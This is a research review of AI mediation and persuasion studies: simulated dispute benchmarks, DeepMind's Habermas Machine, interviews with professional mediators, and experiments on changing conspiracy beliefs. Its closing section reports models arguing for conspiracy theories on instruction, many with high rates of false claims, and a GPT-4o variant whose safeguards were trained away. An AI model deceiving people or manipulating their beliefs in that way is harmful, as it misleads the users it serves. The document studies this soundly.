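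The choice of disputes may also exaggerate the difference between the original and altered versions. The test includes the originals because they failed three times without a mediator, which keeps their unmediated scores low. The altered versions did not have to meet this condition, so some may have gone fairly well without a mediator.

The gain also varied with the area of conflict. Averaged over the eight mediators, it was 41.3 on transactional disputes and 16.6 on disputes inside an organisation. The four best mediators all closed more than half the gap on transactional disputes. Many older collections of negotiations, including the KODIS jersey disputes, are transactional, so results on them may overstate how well models mediate. But each area has only five underlying disputes, so a few unusual ones could shift its average considerably. Qwen3-30B, the weakest mediator overall, had the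 best score of all eight on healthcare (48.6) and a negative score on transactions (−7.9), a pattern that is hard to explain by skill.

### Mediators who get in the way

*ProMediate* (Liu, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues, 2025) had earlier tested two kinds of mediator on six training exercises from Harvard Law School's Program on Negotiation. The exercises have several parties and topics, and take students two or three hours. Claude Sonnet 4 played the parties, and both mediators ran on GPT-4.1. The generic mediator had two simple instructions, about when to speak and what to say. The "socially intelligent" one looked for misunderstandings, bad feeling, faulty reasoning and failures of communication. If these seemed urgent enough for it to speak, it drafted three strategies and used the best.

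The researchers measured consensus change, the average agreement over the last ten turns minus the average over the first ten. Each figure below is an average over 30 conversations.

| How the parties behave | No mediator | Generic mediator | Socially intelligent mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accommodating | 18.74% | 20.13% | 22.59% |
| Avoiding | 17.49% | 14.31% | 13.25% |
| No set style | 11.36% | 10.93% | 11.39% |
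| Competing | 6.83% | 7.01% | 10.65% |

Liu and colleagues emphasise the results for competing parties, where the socially intelligent mediator achieved 10.65% and the generic mediator 7.01%. Compared with having no mediator, the generic one added almost nothing, and the socially intelligent one added 3.8 points, about the same as it added with accommodating parties. Each average comes from only 30 conversations, so some of that gain could be chance. Parties who were avoiding conflict ended up further apart with either mediator than with none. They had instructions to settle the easy topics first and sidestep the hard ones, and a mediator who keeps raising the hard ones may disrupt that approach.

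The improvement from a better procedure suggests that some of the mediators in SoCRATES might have scored higher with more guidance, since they had only brief general instructions like those of the generic mediator. The chatbots IFIT tested scored higher when it added a paragraph to its requests.

Liu and colleagues also asked a model judge to rate how well each message dealt with the problems in the conversation. The ratings had almost no correlation (0.01) with how much faster agreement grew after the message. Liu and colleagues suggest that this is because stubborn parties reject good advice, and because a good mediator sometimes has to bring a hidden disagreement into the open, which lowers consensus for a while. Both happen in real mediation, but the judge may also have given high ratings to messages that only sounded skilful. Either way, the result weakens the case for testing mediators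 by scoring their messages alone.

A simulation can reward a mediator for preventing the test from taking place. This happened with CC-Mediation, a set of 1,661 cross-cultural conversations on which models had been poor at choosing when to step in. Lee and colleagues also measured the effect of the mediator's message. GPT-4o-mini continued the conversation after the message, and a model judge placed each later reply on a six-stage scale, from denying cultural differences to combining several cultural perspectives. Without special guidance, the six models moved the speaker forward by an average of 0.68 to 1.44 stages over the rest of the conversation.

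Messages sent at the wrong moment often did better than messages sent at the right one. For Gemma-2-9B, mistimed messages averaged 0.99 and well-timed ones 0.66. Lee and colleagues traced this to the instruction that made GPT-4o-mini start each quarrel. If the mediator spoke before that turn, the conversation continued without the instruction, so the quarrel never started and the speakers stayed on good terms. When they recalculated the effect using only well-timed messages, further training had improved all three of the models they trained.

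### Agreement without satisfaction

All these tests count more agreement (or, in CC-Mediation, more tolerance) as success. In SoCRATES, the consensus score is the same whether one party gives in on every topic or both parties make concessions to get what each wants most. The 100 points influence how the parties behave but, unlike in a Nash product, don't enter the score. A mediator could therefore score well by pressing whichever side is more willing to give in. Yun and colleagues acknowledge that their score omits the parties' satisfaction, the fairness of the process and whether trust has recovered.

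*Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes AgentMediation, a system that simulates the mediation of 330 civil disputes. The disputes come from a database published by China's Supreme People's Court, and the case descriptions omit the mediation. In more than 14,000 simulations, a mediator heard both sides, received the facts, proposed a solution and let the parties bargain over it. DeepSeek-V3 played all the roles in the main experiments. A mediation counted as successful if every party accepted the final solution.

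Parties given no instructions about how to behave settled 82% of disputes. The rate dropped to 29% when one party became competitive and to 11% when all of them did. Chen and colleagues ran no comparison without a mediator, so it is unclear how much the mediator contributed to these rates. The 82% is also much higher than the results in SoCRATES would suggest, probably because they did not remove disputes that would have settled anyway.

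Parties who all put the other side first accepted the final terms in 97% of disputes, and parties who all looked for a solution that suited everyone accepted them in 99%. A model judge gave the two groups almost the same scores for consensus, 75.5 and 76.3 out of 100. But the accommodating parties rated their own satisfaction at 53.4, compared with 61.1 for the others. Chen and colleagues call this "surface-level consensus". A benchmark that measures only agreement would score the two groups as nearly equal.

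Satisfaction, however, is hard to measure in a simulation. Chen and colleagues compared the model's ratings with those of legal experts using Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.67 for the risk that the dispute would go to court, 0.52 for consensus and only 0.36 for satisfaction. The experts' agreement with one another about satisfaction was similarly low (0.34). *ProMediConv* (2026), a newer benchmark for legal mediation, tracks changes in each party's behaviour during the conversation rather than relying only on the final outcome.

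AgentMediation also tested how much of the relevant law the mediator cited, which an agreement score does not measure. Without a legal search tool, DeepSeek-V3 cited about 30% of the legal provisions that human experts had listed for a case, and with the tool it cited 36%. Parties who trust such a mediator might accept a settlement that ignores one of their rights.

### Whether simulated disputants behave like people

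To check their judge, Yun and colleagues had two graduate students, supervised by a researcher with training in negotiation, rate 1,844 short exchanges from 144 conversations. The judge's scores had a correlation of 0.82 with the students' ratings, where 1 would mean that the two rose and fell exactly together. A judge that scored every topic at every turn, as in ProMediate, reached only 0.37, apparently because talk about other topics distorted its scores. (Liu and colleagues found that people agreed with their judge 91% of the time about which of two passages showed more consensus, but that is an easier task.) Replacing DeepSeek-V3.2 with Qwen3-235B as the judge hardly changed the average consensus gain and left the ranking of the mediators broadly similar.

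This is good evidence that the judge can tell how far two parties agree, but it doesn't show whether people would have reached that agreement, because the students and the judge were all reading conversations between models.

The researchers checked the disputants less thoroughly. They set DeepSeek-V3.2 to different levels of emotional reactivity and asked crowdworkers which of two conversations had the more reactive party. Their answers matched the settings 87% of the time. So the model can act more reactive on request, but this doesn't show that it behaves like people in real disputes.

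In a more direct comparison, Chen and colleagues had legal experts write out how the mediation might have gone in 20 real cases. Legal experts then compared these versions with simulated ones on 18 points. Most comparisons were ties, and Chen and colleagues describe the simulations as largely indistinguishable from real mediation, although the human-written versions were reconstructions rather than transcripts. The experts thought that the simulated parties communicated more effectively in half of the cases, and that the human-written ones did so in 5%. They preferred the simulated parties for avoiding offence in 30% of cases, and the human-written ones in 5%. The simulated parties' good manners are a reason to doubt that they behave like real disputants.

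Research on simulated chatbot users supports the same conclusion. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) cites a growing number of studies in which models playing users were more predictable, cooperative and orderly than people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) had 451 people work through 165 tasks with an AI assistant and compared them with 31 models playing the same role. The models consistently gave more positive feedback, and more capable models weren't reliably more lifelike. These findings may not fully apply to disputes, because seeking help from an assistant is very different from seeking a refund from an opponent. *Evaluating Behavioral Alignment in Conflict Dialogue* (2025) compared models with people in disputes and found that GPT-4.1 came closest to people in language and emotion, while Claude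 3.7 Sonnet came closest in strategy.

It isn't clear whether simulated disputants make mediation look easier or harder than it is. Cooperative disputants should make it look easier. But SoCRATES discards disputes that the parties settle without a mediator, and the remaining parties have instructions to get the best outcome for themselves. Simulated parties also don't get tired or pay legal fees, so they lack some of the reasons people have for giving in.

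The ranking of the mediators is probably more reliable than the size of their gains. When Yun and colleagues had Qwen3-235B play the disputants for three of the mediators, the gains changed but each mediator kept roughly the same strengths and weaknesses. But two language models may share habits that people don't have. A better check would be to test the same mediators on the same disputes with human disputants and see whether the same models did best. Yun and colleagues didn't use human disputants, but other experiments have people on both sides of the dispute, including *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (2026), which again uses the argument over the jersey.

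## Experiments in which models mediate between real people

Real people are a better test of a mediator than simulated disputants because they can turn down a sensible compromise out of pride or suspicion. Google DeepMind ran the largest experiments of this kind, using a system its researchers built to help small groups find common ground on political questions. They called it the Habermas Machine, after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would come to agree.

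### The forerunner

Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022) described an earlier version in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*. They recruited 3,211 people in the UK and put them in small groups to answer questions such as whether to lower speed limits. Each person wrote an opinion, then Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model, wrote 16 candidate statements for the group. A reward model trained on earlier participants' ratings took one person's opinion and one candidate at a time and predicted how strongly that person would agree.

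The system then had to turn several people's predicted scores into one score for the group. It used a formula from welfare economics:

Group score = [(u₁^(1−α) + u₂^(1−α) + … + uₙ^(1−α)) ÷ n]^(1/(1−α))

Each *u* is one person's predicted agreement, *n* is the number of people, and α sets how heavily the formula penalises inequality in their predicted agreement. At α = 0 the result is the ordinary average. As α approaches 1 it becomes the geometric mean, which ranks statements in the same order as the Nash product if having no deal is worth zero to everyone. As α grows without limit, the result approaches the predicted agreement of the least satisfied person.

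Suppose three people's predicted scores are 7, 7 and 1 for one statement, and 4, 4 and 4 for another. The first statement has the higher average, 5 to 4. The second has the higher geometric mean, 4 to about 3.7, and the higher predicted score for the least satisfied person, 4 to 1.

Bakker and colleagues found no reliable difference between the formulas, either in average agreement or in the agreement of the least satisfied member. They suggest that statements chosen using the simple average already reflected minority views, and they used the average for their main results.

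Groups were split about half the time before they saw any statements. In 40.8% of those cases, the model produced at least one statement that everyone at least somewhat agreed with. Participants preferred the model's best statement to the best opinion from another group member 65% of the time, but those opinions were easy to beat because the members had been giving their own views, not looking for a compromise.

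In a more informative test, the researchers sometimes left one or two members' opinions out of the model's input without telling anyone. Those members agreed with the resulting statement less than the others did, by 0.47 points on a seven-point scale, but rated its quality about the same. The model was therefore using what people had written, not just producing pleasant sentences that anyone would accept.

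### How the Habermas Machine works

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, replaced the scores with rankings and added a round of criticism. A group of about five people spends roughly 15 minutes on each question:

1. Each person privately writes an opinion of 10 to 200 words.
2. A version of Chinchilla with further training reads all the opinions and writes 16 candidate group statements.
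3. A smaller reward model predicts how each person would rank the 16.
4. The system combines the predicted rankings, as in an election, and keeps the winner. It repeats the process to produce several winners.
5. The participants rank these winners themselves, and the same voting method picks the group's choice.
6. Each person privately writes a critique of that statement.
7. The system uses the critiques to write revised statements, the participants rank those, and each person finally chooses between the best initial statement and the best revised one.

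The participants know that an algorithm wrote the statements, and they never talk to one another.

To see how the voting works, suppose that Ann, Ben and Cara are discussing the cycle lane and the system has written only three statements: build the lane, try it for six months, or leave the road alone. The reward model predicts these rankings:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
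| Ann | Build | Try | Leave |
| Ben | Leave | Try | Build |
| Cara | Try | Build | Leave |

Counting first choices gives a three-way tie, but the Habermas Machine uses the Schulze method, which compares the statements in pairs. Ben and Cara prefer "try" to "build", and Ann and Cara prefer "try" to "leave". "Try" wins both comparisons by two to one, so the group sees that statement.

Sometimes the contests form a cycle, in which statement A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The Schulze method then compares chains of wins, rating each chain by its narrowest win. It also prevents two almost identical statements from the model from splitting the vote and letting another statement win.

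*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, an essay on the Habermas Machine, points out a problem with scores that rankings avoid. Adding up scores assumes that one person's 6 means the same as another's, and it rewards people who exaggerate. But rankings don't record how strongly people feel. If Cara had put "build" first, "build" would have beaten both alternatives by two to one, however much Ben hated it. Giving everyone an equal vote doesn't protect a minority, so that protection depends largely on the round of critiques.

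### Preferring a statement, moving closer and settling

People can agree in three ways that are easy to confuse. The two neighbours, whose support for the lane stands at 20 and 80 out of 100, might both prefer a statement asking the council to publish its accident figures, while keeping their views of the lane. Their support might move to 40 and 60, yet they might still reject every plan. Or they might settle on a six-month trial while disagreeing about the lane as much as before. Tessler and colleagues measured which statements people preferred and whether their opinions moved, but participants in the experiments had no dispute to settle.

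To compare the machine with human mediators, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and picked one member of each at random to mediate. The mediators were trained and earned a bonus for each statement their group preferred. In each round, the others saw one statement from the mediator and one from the machine, with no critiques. They preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44%.

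This is a modest lead over people who were not professional mediators. The machine's statements were also longer (about 126 words versus 105), and participants tended to prefer longer statements. After the researchers adjusted for length, participants still agreed more strongly with the machine's statements.

Another 155 people, who weren't in the groups, judged the same kinds of statements. They found the machine's clearer, more informative and better at capturing the majority's view. Their ratings didn't differ significantly on whether a statement summarised the opinions fairly, included the minority's view or was polarising. Tessler and colleagues' abstract nevertheless describes the machine's statements as more "unbiased". The closest support for this is that the judges thought the human statements more likely to express the writer's own opinion. That is evidence that the machine's statements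 were more detached, but weaker evidence that they treated everyone's views more fairly.

The critiques helped. In three further sets of groups, people chose the revised statement over the initial one 64% to 68% of the time. To test whether they did so only because they had put effort into criticising the first version, the researchers had 245 more people write critiques, then showed them some statements that used the critiques and some that ignored them. The groups ranked the statements that used the critiques higher.

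To find out whether opinions moved, the researchers measured the gap between the percentage of a group that agreed with a position and the percentage that disagreed. A group of five that splits three to two scores 20 points, and one that splits four to one scores 60, so one person changing sides can add 40 points. After deliberation the average score was about 8 points higher, which is equivalent to one such switch in every five groups. In the first set of groups, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

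A control experiment tested whether reading other people's views could have caused this without the machine. In it, 372 people read and rated one another's opinions but saw no group statements, and their agreement did not change, so the statements seem to matter. But reading four paragraphs isn't the same as having a discussion, so the experiment can't show whether the machine does better than an ordinary conversation would.

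In an exploratory analysis, Tessler and colleagues found that opinions converged by a similar amount when a human mediator's statement beat the machine's. They suggest that the convergence may come from the procedure of gathering private views and proposing a common statement, whoever writes it, but this needs a proper test. Participants also gave their final ratings immediately after the session, so how long the change lasts is unknown.

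### How much the minority counted

The researchers used another program to place each opinion and each group statement on a scale from "agree" to "disagree", then estimated how much weight the statements gave to each side. When a group was split, the minority made up 29% of the members on average, and the initial statements gave the minority's opinions a weight of 0.29. The weight rose to 0.36 after the critiques.

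The measure is rough, since the program's placement of people's written opinions correlated at 0.64 with the ratings those people gave. Still, the result fits a sensible explanation in which the first statement leans towards the majority, the minority objects, and the revision moves somewhat towards the minority's view.

The original majority grew in 29% to 32% of rounds, while the minority grew in only 20% to 26%. The minority could therefore get more than its share of the wording and still lose supporters. Whether that is a fault depends on why those supporters changed their minds. Tessler and colleagues found no link between how many majority-leaning statements a group had seen and how far its members moved towards the majority, which is evidence against the idea that repetition wore people down.

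### The citizens' assembly

Most of the 5,734 participants came from an online recruitment platform. For one experiment, the Sortition Foundation, a non-profit that selects members for citizens' assemblies, recruited 200 people who together matched the UK population on age, gender, ethnicity, income and region. They met online for an hour a week for three weeks in spring 2023 and discussed nine questions with the machine as mediator. Agreement within groups rose, as it had in the other experiments.

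Because every group had the same questions, the researchers could also check whether separate groups moved in the same direction. They found some evidence of this on five questions:

| Position | Agreed before | Agreed after |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the UK | 39% | 51% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
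| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero emissions | 75% | 80% |

The evidence was stronger for prisons and asylum than for the other three. Views on Brexit didn't change.

Four of the five shifts are towards positions that British voters usually associate with the left, which could mean that the machine pushed people there. Tessler and colleagues tested this by checking whether groups moved further towards agreement when more of their statements leaned that way. The relationship was positive but not statistically significant. That rules out a large bias but not a small one, which would still matter if the same mediator served a whole country. There was also no control group without the machine to show what an ordinary assembly would have done.

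The event left out the expert testimony and fact-finding that citizens' assemblies normally include, and the machine doesn't check facts. If everyone in a group shares a false belief, their common ground may include it.

### Criticisms of the Habermas Machine

Some critics object that the participants never meet. *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, argues that AI should strengthen the human and relational side of democratic participation. Tessler and colleagues accept that their method may lose non-verbal cues and the chance to build relationships. But they say privacy has advantages, because people who write alone needn't worry about looking bad and can't be talked over. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* adds that participants usually felt they had influenced the outcome and almost never felt unwanted pressure. It concedes that people may need to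 trust one another to carry out a decision, which the experiments did not test.

Models can also assist people who talk to each other directly. The same essay cites research by Gelauff and colleagues (2023) on Stanford University's online platform for deliberative polls, where people hold live group discussions. Participants rated discussions with an automated moderator about as highly as those with a human one.

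Another worry is that a system looking for statements everyone will endorse may learn to write bland ones that say very little. The outside judges' ratings suggest that this didn't happen in groups of five. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* acknowledges that it could in much larger groups, and proposes working in layers. A thousand residents would sit at 100 virtual tables of ten, and the machine would find common ground at each table. It would then do the same for clusters of ten tables, and finally for the ten clusters. People could inspect the statements at every layer to see where a view had dropped out. But if one person at every table held the same view, it could disappear before the second layer, even though 100 people held it. The essay says the idea still needs testing.

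The deepest disagreement is about who frames the question and what counts as success. The participants didn't choose their topics. A language model generated thousands of questions from 175 examples written by the researchers, who then removed any generated questions likely to provoke offensive comments. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises several critics who regard such decisions as political. Palomo Hernández argues that the training data, the target and the voting rule all build in a particular idea of what deliberation is for. Volpe objects that Habermas never made consensus the goal of deliberation, so designing a machine to pursue it misinterprets his work.

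Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement can record a disagreement, and that people may endorse it because they think the process was fair. This is a reasonable defence of what the machine could do, but they trained it to maximise endorsement, and the statements it wrote in their experiments typically used "we" for the whole group. On framing, *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* suggests building the machine into online systems for large public dialogues, which could help the public set the agenda for formal deliberations such as citizens' assemblies.

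Some people may refuse to take part in discussions mediated by AI. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study in which 1,850 Germans considered several uses of AI in deliberation. They were less willing to join a discussion if AI helped to run it, especially those who were already sceptical about AI. They hadn't seen any statements from a model, so experience might change their minds. But if sceptics stayed away, an assembly would no longer represent the public.

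### Suggesting kinder words

A model can also help people with their wording while they talk to each other directly. Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, tried this with 1,574 Americans in October 2022. They paired people who disagreed about gun laws and had them chat online. In randomly chosen pairs, GPT-3 offered one of the two people help with every other message. It suggested three versions of the message: one restated the partner's point, one acknowledged the partner's view as legitimate, and one was just more polite. The writer could send any of these, edit them or keep the original.

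People accepted about two-thirds of the 2,742 offers. The messages they chose covered the same topics as the ones they replaced, but expressed more positive emotion, more agreement and more acknowledgement of the other person. By the definitions used here, this is closer to moderation than to mediation, because GPT-3 proposed no terms.

The suggestions most benefited the partners of the people who received them. Partners of people who had received at least one suggestion rated the conversation 4 percentage points higher than people in unassisted chats did, on questions such as whether they felt heard and understood. They also scored 2.5 points higher on respect for political opponents in general, and about 6 points higher in chats long enough for all four planned suggestions. The 6-point figure should be treated with some caution, because only 44% of participants were in chats that ran to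 full length and it assumes that the suggestions did not influence who stayed.

The people who received the suggestions didn't report a better conversation, although their respect for opponents rose by a similar amount. This makes sense, because the suggestions were meant to make the other person feel understood. (It is a little uncomfortable that the partner was often responding to a sentence the writer had approved but not written.)

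Opinions on gun laws moved slightly in all the chats, but no further in the assisted ones than in the rest. Argyle and colleagues had predicted this and consider it reassuring, since they wanted to improve conversations without steering anyone's politics. When they contacted participants again nearly three months later, they found no evidence that the benefits had lasted.

Heide-Jørgensen, Eady and Rasmussen (2025), in *Understanding the success and failure of online political debate*, used a language model to vary political messages and asked people in the US and the UK to reply. Messages that gave reasons, kept a respectful tone and showed willingness to compromise made a high-quality reply about 1.6 to 2 times as likely, but didn't change political attitudes. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* (2025), people discussed controversial topics in small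 groups and could receive suggested messages. When the suggestions took account of relationships within the group, communication stayed positive even in groups with mixed opinions.

Groups that used the Habermas Machine moved closer together on the issues, although their members never spoke to each other. Argyle and colleagues' chat assistant led partners to treat each other better, but they stayed about as far apart on the issues as pairs without it.

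### People with something to settle

*AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* studies something closer to what a lawyer would call mediation. People play the buyer and the seller in the argument over the basketball jersey. Either a language model or a novice human mediates, following the same instructions. The researchers ask whether the model is better at stopping anger from escalating, and whether it can help the two sides find trades that benefit both. The title suggests that the results were encouraging on both questions.

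Two features of the design limit the comparison. Novices are a weak standard, because untrained mediators made no significant difference to how often people settled the same dispute in Hale and colleagues' earlier study. The human and the model can also both see how each side has divided 100 points among the issues, which is fair but removes much of the work of finding out what people want.

*Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026) describes a system that interviews people before mediation starts and writes a report for use in the joint session. The researchers tested it on a conflict between roommates, in two studies with 38 and 22 participants. They asked participants right afterwards how well prepared they felt, but did not test a joint session. The studies could have missed modest effects because the samples were small, and people who feel prepared may still not reach a good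 agreement.

### What professional mediators do

Professional mediators deal with many things that never arise in these experiments. For *MedAIting with the Mediators*, Garcia Ayala, Wee and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 mediators with an average of 13.6 years' experience, 16 in the United States and five in the United Arab Emirates. Most worked on disputes between colleagues, businesses or divorcing couples.

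Tessler and colleagues call the Habermas Machine a "caucus mediator", after the private meetings that mediators hold with each side. Thirteen of the interviewees hold such meetings and use them to ask questions. A mediator might ask someone in private whether they could really pay what they are offering, because the question would humiliate them if the other side heard it. The Habermas Machine works only from what people choose to write, without follow-up questions.

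That matters when the stated problem isn't the real one. Caleb, a school mediator (the researchers changed or shortened the names they use), imagined someone who makes a demand about a room's temperature because an uncle died of pneumonia three years earlier. The librarian in the window story got an honest answer the first time she asked why, but the person in Caleb's example would probably have to trust the mediator before giving one.

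Trust is also easy to lose. Caleb once worked with a group of Central American students and a group of Armenian students who often fought. His junior colleague, who shared a background with the Central American students, started using Spanish slang with them and then telling them off. The Armenian students withdrew and the mediation stalled. Caleb had to cut his colleague off and change the subject without making a scene. Improvising like this was a large part of the job for the people interviewed, whose formal training in the US typically lasts about 40 hours.

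The experiments also mostly assume that participants act in good faith. Noah, a business mediator, described lawyers who came to posture instead of settling. He dealt with one by turning his attention to the company's chief executive and finance director. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* acknowledges that the Habermas Machine treats people's opinions as sincere, and that participants might learn to manipulate it. Participants in a paid experiment have little to gain by writing an extreme opinion to pull the compromise toward their side, but someone going through a divorce could gain a great deal.

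Inequality between the parties can be even harder to detect. Ivy told the researchers about a session with a couple that seemed to go well until the husband messaged her that his wife was verbally abusive and that they couldn't continue together. She said she wouldn't have noticed otherwise. A system that gives both spouses an equal vote would treat an answer given out of fear as a genuine preference. Human mediators can miss this too, but in this case the husband was willing to tell Ivy.

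Several interviewees didn't regard a signed agreement as the main aim. Mike said people sometimes come to get things off their chest, agree to disagree and go back to work. For Mae, success means two people can go back to "either a pleasant or neutral relationship". A study that counted settlements would record the cases Mike described as failures, and one that measured opinions might find no change.

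Sixteen of the 21 mediators were still interested in a system that would help during a session without taking over, for instance by listing the issues or suggesting questions, and eight wanted help drafting agreements. Sophie, a divorce mediator, thought people could learn from a model that their chances in court were worse than they believed, which she felt unable to tell them herself. Garcia Ayala and colleagues sketched three such assistants but did not build or test them, and they concluded that each would create new work for the mediator.

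Lina had seen a real case in which a model proposed a settlement figure, the parties fixed on it, and the talks stalled. She thought AI could replace judges but not mediators.

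## Controlled experiments on belief change after talking to a model

Persuasion experiments are easier to run than mediation experiments because they need only one participant at a time and nobody has to reach an agreement, so researchers have run them with far more people. Many use a design popularized by an attempt to talk people out of conspiracy theories.

### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

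Many psychologists have thought that evidence can do little against a conspiracy theory, because believing it meets a need, such as the wish to feel in control. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, suspected that earlier corrections had simply been too general. Believers often know a great deal about their theory, and two people who hold the same one may have quite different reasons. A language model can answer the reasons that a particular person gives. The researchers tested this in two experiments with American adults. The first went as follows:

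1. Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo condensed the theory into a sentence, and they rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. Only people who leaned towards believing it continued.
2. Chance assigned 60% of them to the treatment group and 40% to the control group.
3. The treatment group had three rounds of conversation with GPT-4 Turbo, which had their reasons in front of it and instructions to argue against the theory. The control group chatted with the model about something neutral.
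4. Everyone rated the same sentence again.
5. They rated it once more after 10 days and after two months.

Because the control group chatted with the same model, any difference between the groups should come from the model's arguments. Belief fell by 16.8 points more in the treatment group than in the control group. In the second experiment, which left out an opening questionnaire about famous conspiracy theories, the difference was 12.3 points. Even people who said their theory was extremely important to how they saw the world lowered their belief by about 6 points.

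The effect also lasted unusually well, with no significant change between the end of the conversation and either follow-up. Even if the 14% of participants who missed the follow-up had all gone back to their original belief, the effect would still have been 12.7 points. This persistence counts against politeness as the main explanation, since someone who agreed with a chatbot to be polite has little reason to repeat that answer two months later.

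Most participants didn't give up their theories, though. Belief dropped below 50, the sceptical side of the scale, for 27.4% of those who talked to the model about their theory, compared with 2.4% of the control group. In Science News' *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone’s belief in conspiracy theories*, the psychologist Robbie Sutton compares a conspiracy theory to junk food, which leaves people hungry, and argues that the needs that led people to these beliefs remain.

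*Science* has since published an expression of concern about the study. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* attributes it to inconsistent screening of participants and problems with the public dataset. The researchers told Retraction Watch that the findings held up in a reanalysis (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*). Their corrected archive of September 2026, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, has 2,044 believers in the main analyses, down from 2,190 in the original paper, and still shows a reduction of about 20% that persists for two months. The figures in points above predate the correction and are best treated as approximate.

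To find the cause of the effect, the same researchers put 1,297 people through eight versions of the conversation with GPT-4 in *Just the facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2025). The effect persisted through most of the changes. It also doesn't seem to depend on people's ideas about machines, since *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) found that it held when participants thought they were talking to a human. Other studies have applied the method to harder cases. *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories* (Rabb, Levontin and colleagues) tested it on beliefs rooted in very old prejudices, and *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* tested it on theories, only days old, about the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024.

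That leaves the evidence itself as the most likely explanation. In the original experiments, a professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the claims they checked as true, 0.8% as misleading and none as false, according to *EXPERT REACTION*, from the science news service Scimex.

### Talking people into them

If true evidence is what persuades people, a model should be worse at arguing for a false theory than against it. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this in four experiments with 3,996 Americans, reported in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. They posted the first results in January 2026 and later added newer models.

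Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and the researchers randomly assigned the model to argue for or against it. They wanted people whose belief could move either way, because committed believers and committed sceptics differ in too many other respects for a fair comparison. An automated fact-check classed 91% of the theories in the first three experiments as false.

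The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o with nearly all its safeguards removed by further training. This model raised belief in the theory by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered belief by 12.1 points when it argued against. In the second experiment, the ordinary GPT-4o raised belief by 11.9 points and lowered it by 12.9. The two effects did not differ significantly in size in either experiment. OpenAI's safeguards made little difference, since the ordinary model tried to promote the theory in 97% of conversations. Both models had explicit permission to invent evidence.

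These experiments had no control group, because people in earlier ones had barely changed their minds after chatting about something else. Random assignment still shows that whether the model argued for or against a theory made a difference of about 26 points in the first experiment. But dividing those 26 points into a rise and a nearly equal fall assumes that belief would not otherwise have changed. In the 2024 experiments, belief fell slightly in the control groups. If it would have done the same here, the models were somewhat better at promoting theories, and somewhat worse at debunking them, than the figures suggest.

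The averages also obscure a difference in how far individual people moved. In the first experiment, 16% of the people who heard the case against their theory moved at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. The promoting model made many people a little more suspicious, while the debunking model got a smaller number to drop the idea. People nevertheless rated the promoting model's arguments as stronger and found it more informative and less adversarial. Costello and colleagues suggest that people rated it more favorably because it affirmed what they already half believed.

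In the third experiment, the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Its arguments against a theory lowered belief by 11.0 points, about as much as before, but its arguments for one now raised belief by only 4.6 points. In about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote a theory, GPT-4o made no real attempt to do so, and often ended up arguing against the theory as it laid out the facts. When it did promote the theory, its effect was 64% as large as it had been without the instruction. True statements can mislead when a speaker selects them carefully and leaves out contrary evidence, and someone who fact-checked such a conversation one claim at a time would find little wrong with it.

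The fourth experiment returned to the permissive instructions and used four newer models:

| Model, when told to promote the theory | Conversations in which it tried | Its claims that were false | Average change in belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 40.7% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21.4% | 3.6% | −14.0 |

GPT-5.2 usually ignored the instruction and argued against the theory, so people believed it less afterward. A capable model can evidently resist this kind of misuse, but the other three didn't. Claude was at least as persuasive as Grok and Gemini, the models with the highest proportions of false claims, even though its own proportion was about half theirs.

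Before the experiment ended, the researchers told participants who had heard the case for a theory that the model had probably misled them. A fresh copy of GPT-4o then read the conversation and rebutted the model's false claims. In the first experiment, this lowered belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its starting level. That is encouraging, but few people outside an experiment will get such a thorough correction within minutes. Because all of these participants received the correction, the experiments can't show how long the false beliefs would have lasted without it.

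In the fourth experiment, the researchers also had participants write a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation and say how likely they would be to share it. After a debunking conversation, the share of people who would publish a post supporting the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points. After a conversation promoting it, the share rose by less than 9 points with Claude and Grok, which was not statistically significant, and didn't change reliably with Gemini. People seem to be more careful about what they would say in public than about how they rate their belief on a slider. Nobody posted anything, so these were only stated intentions.

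### What makes one model more persuasive than another

The largest experiments on persuasion tested which features make a model more or less convincing. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) recruited 76,977 UK adults for conversations with 19 models about 707 political issues. *Science* published the work in December 2025, but the figures here come from the July preprint.

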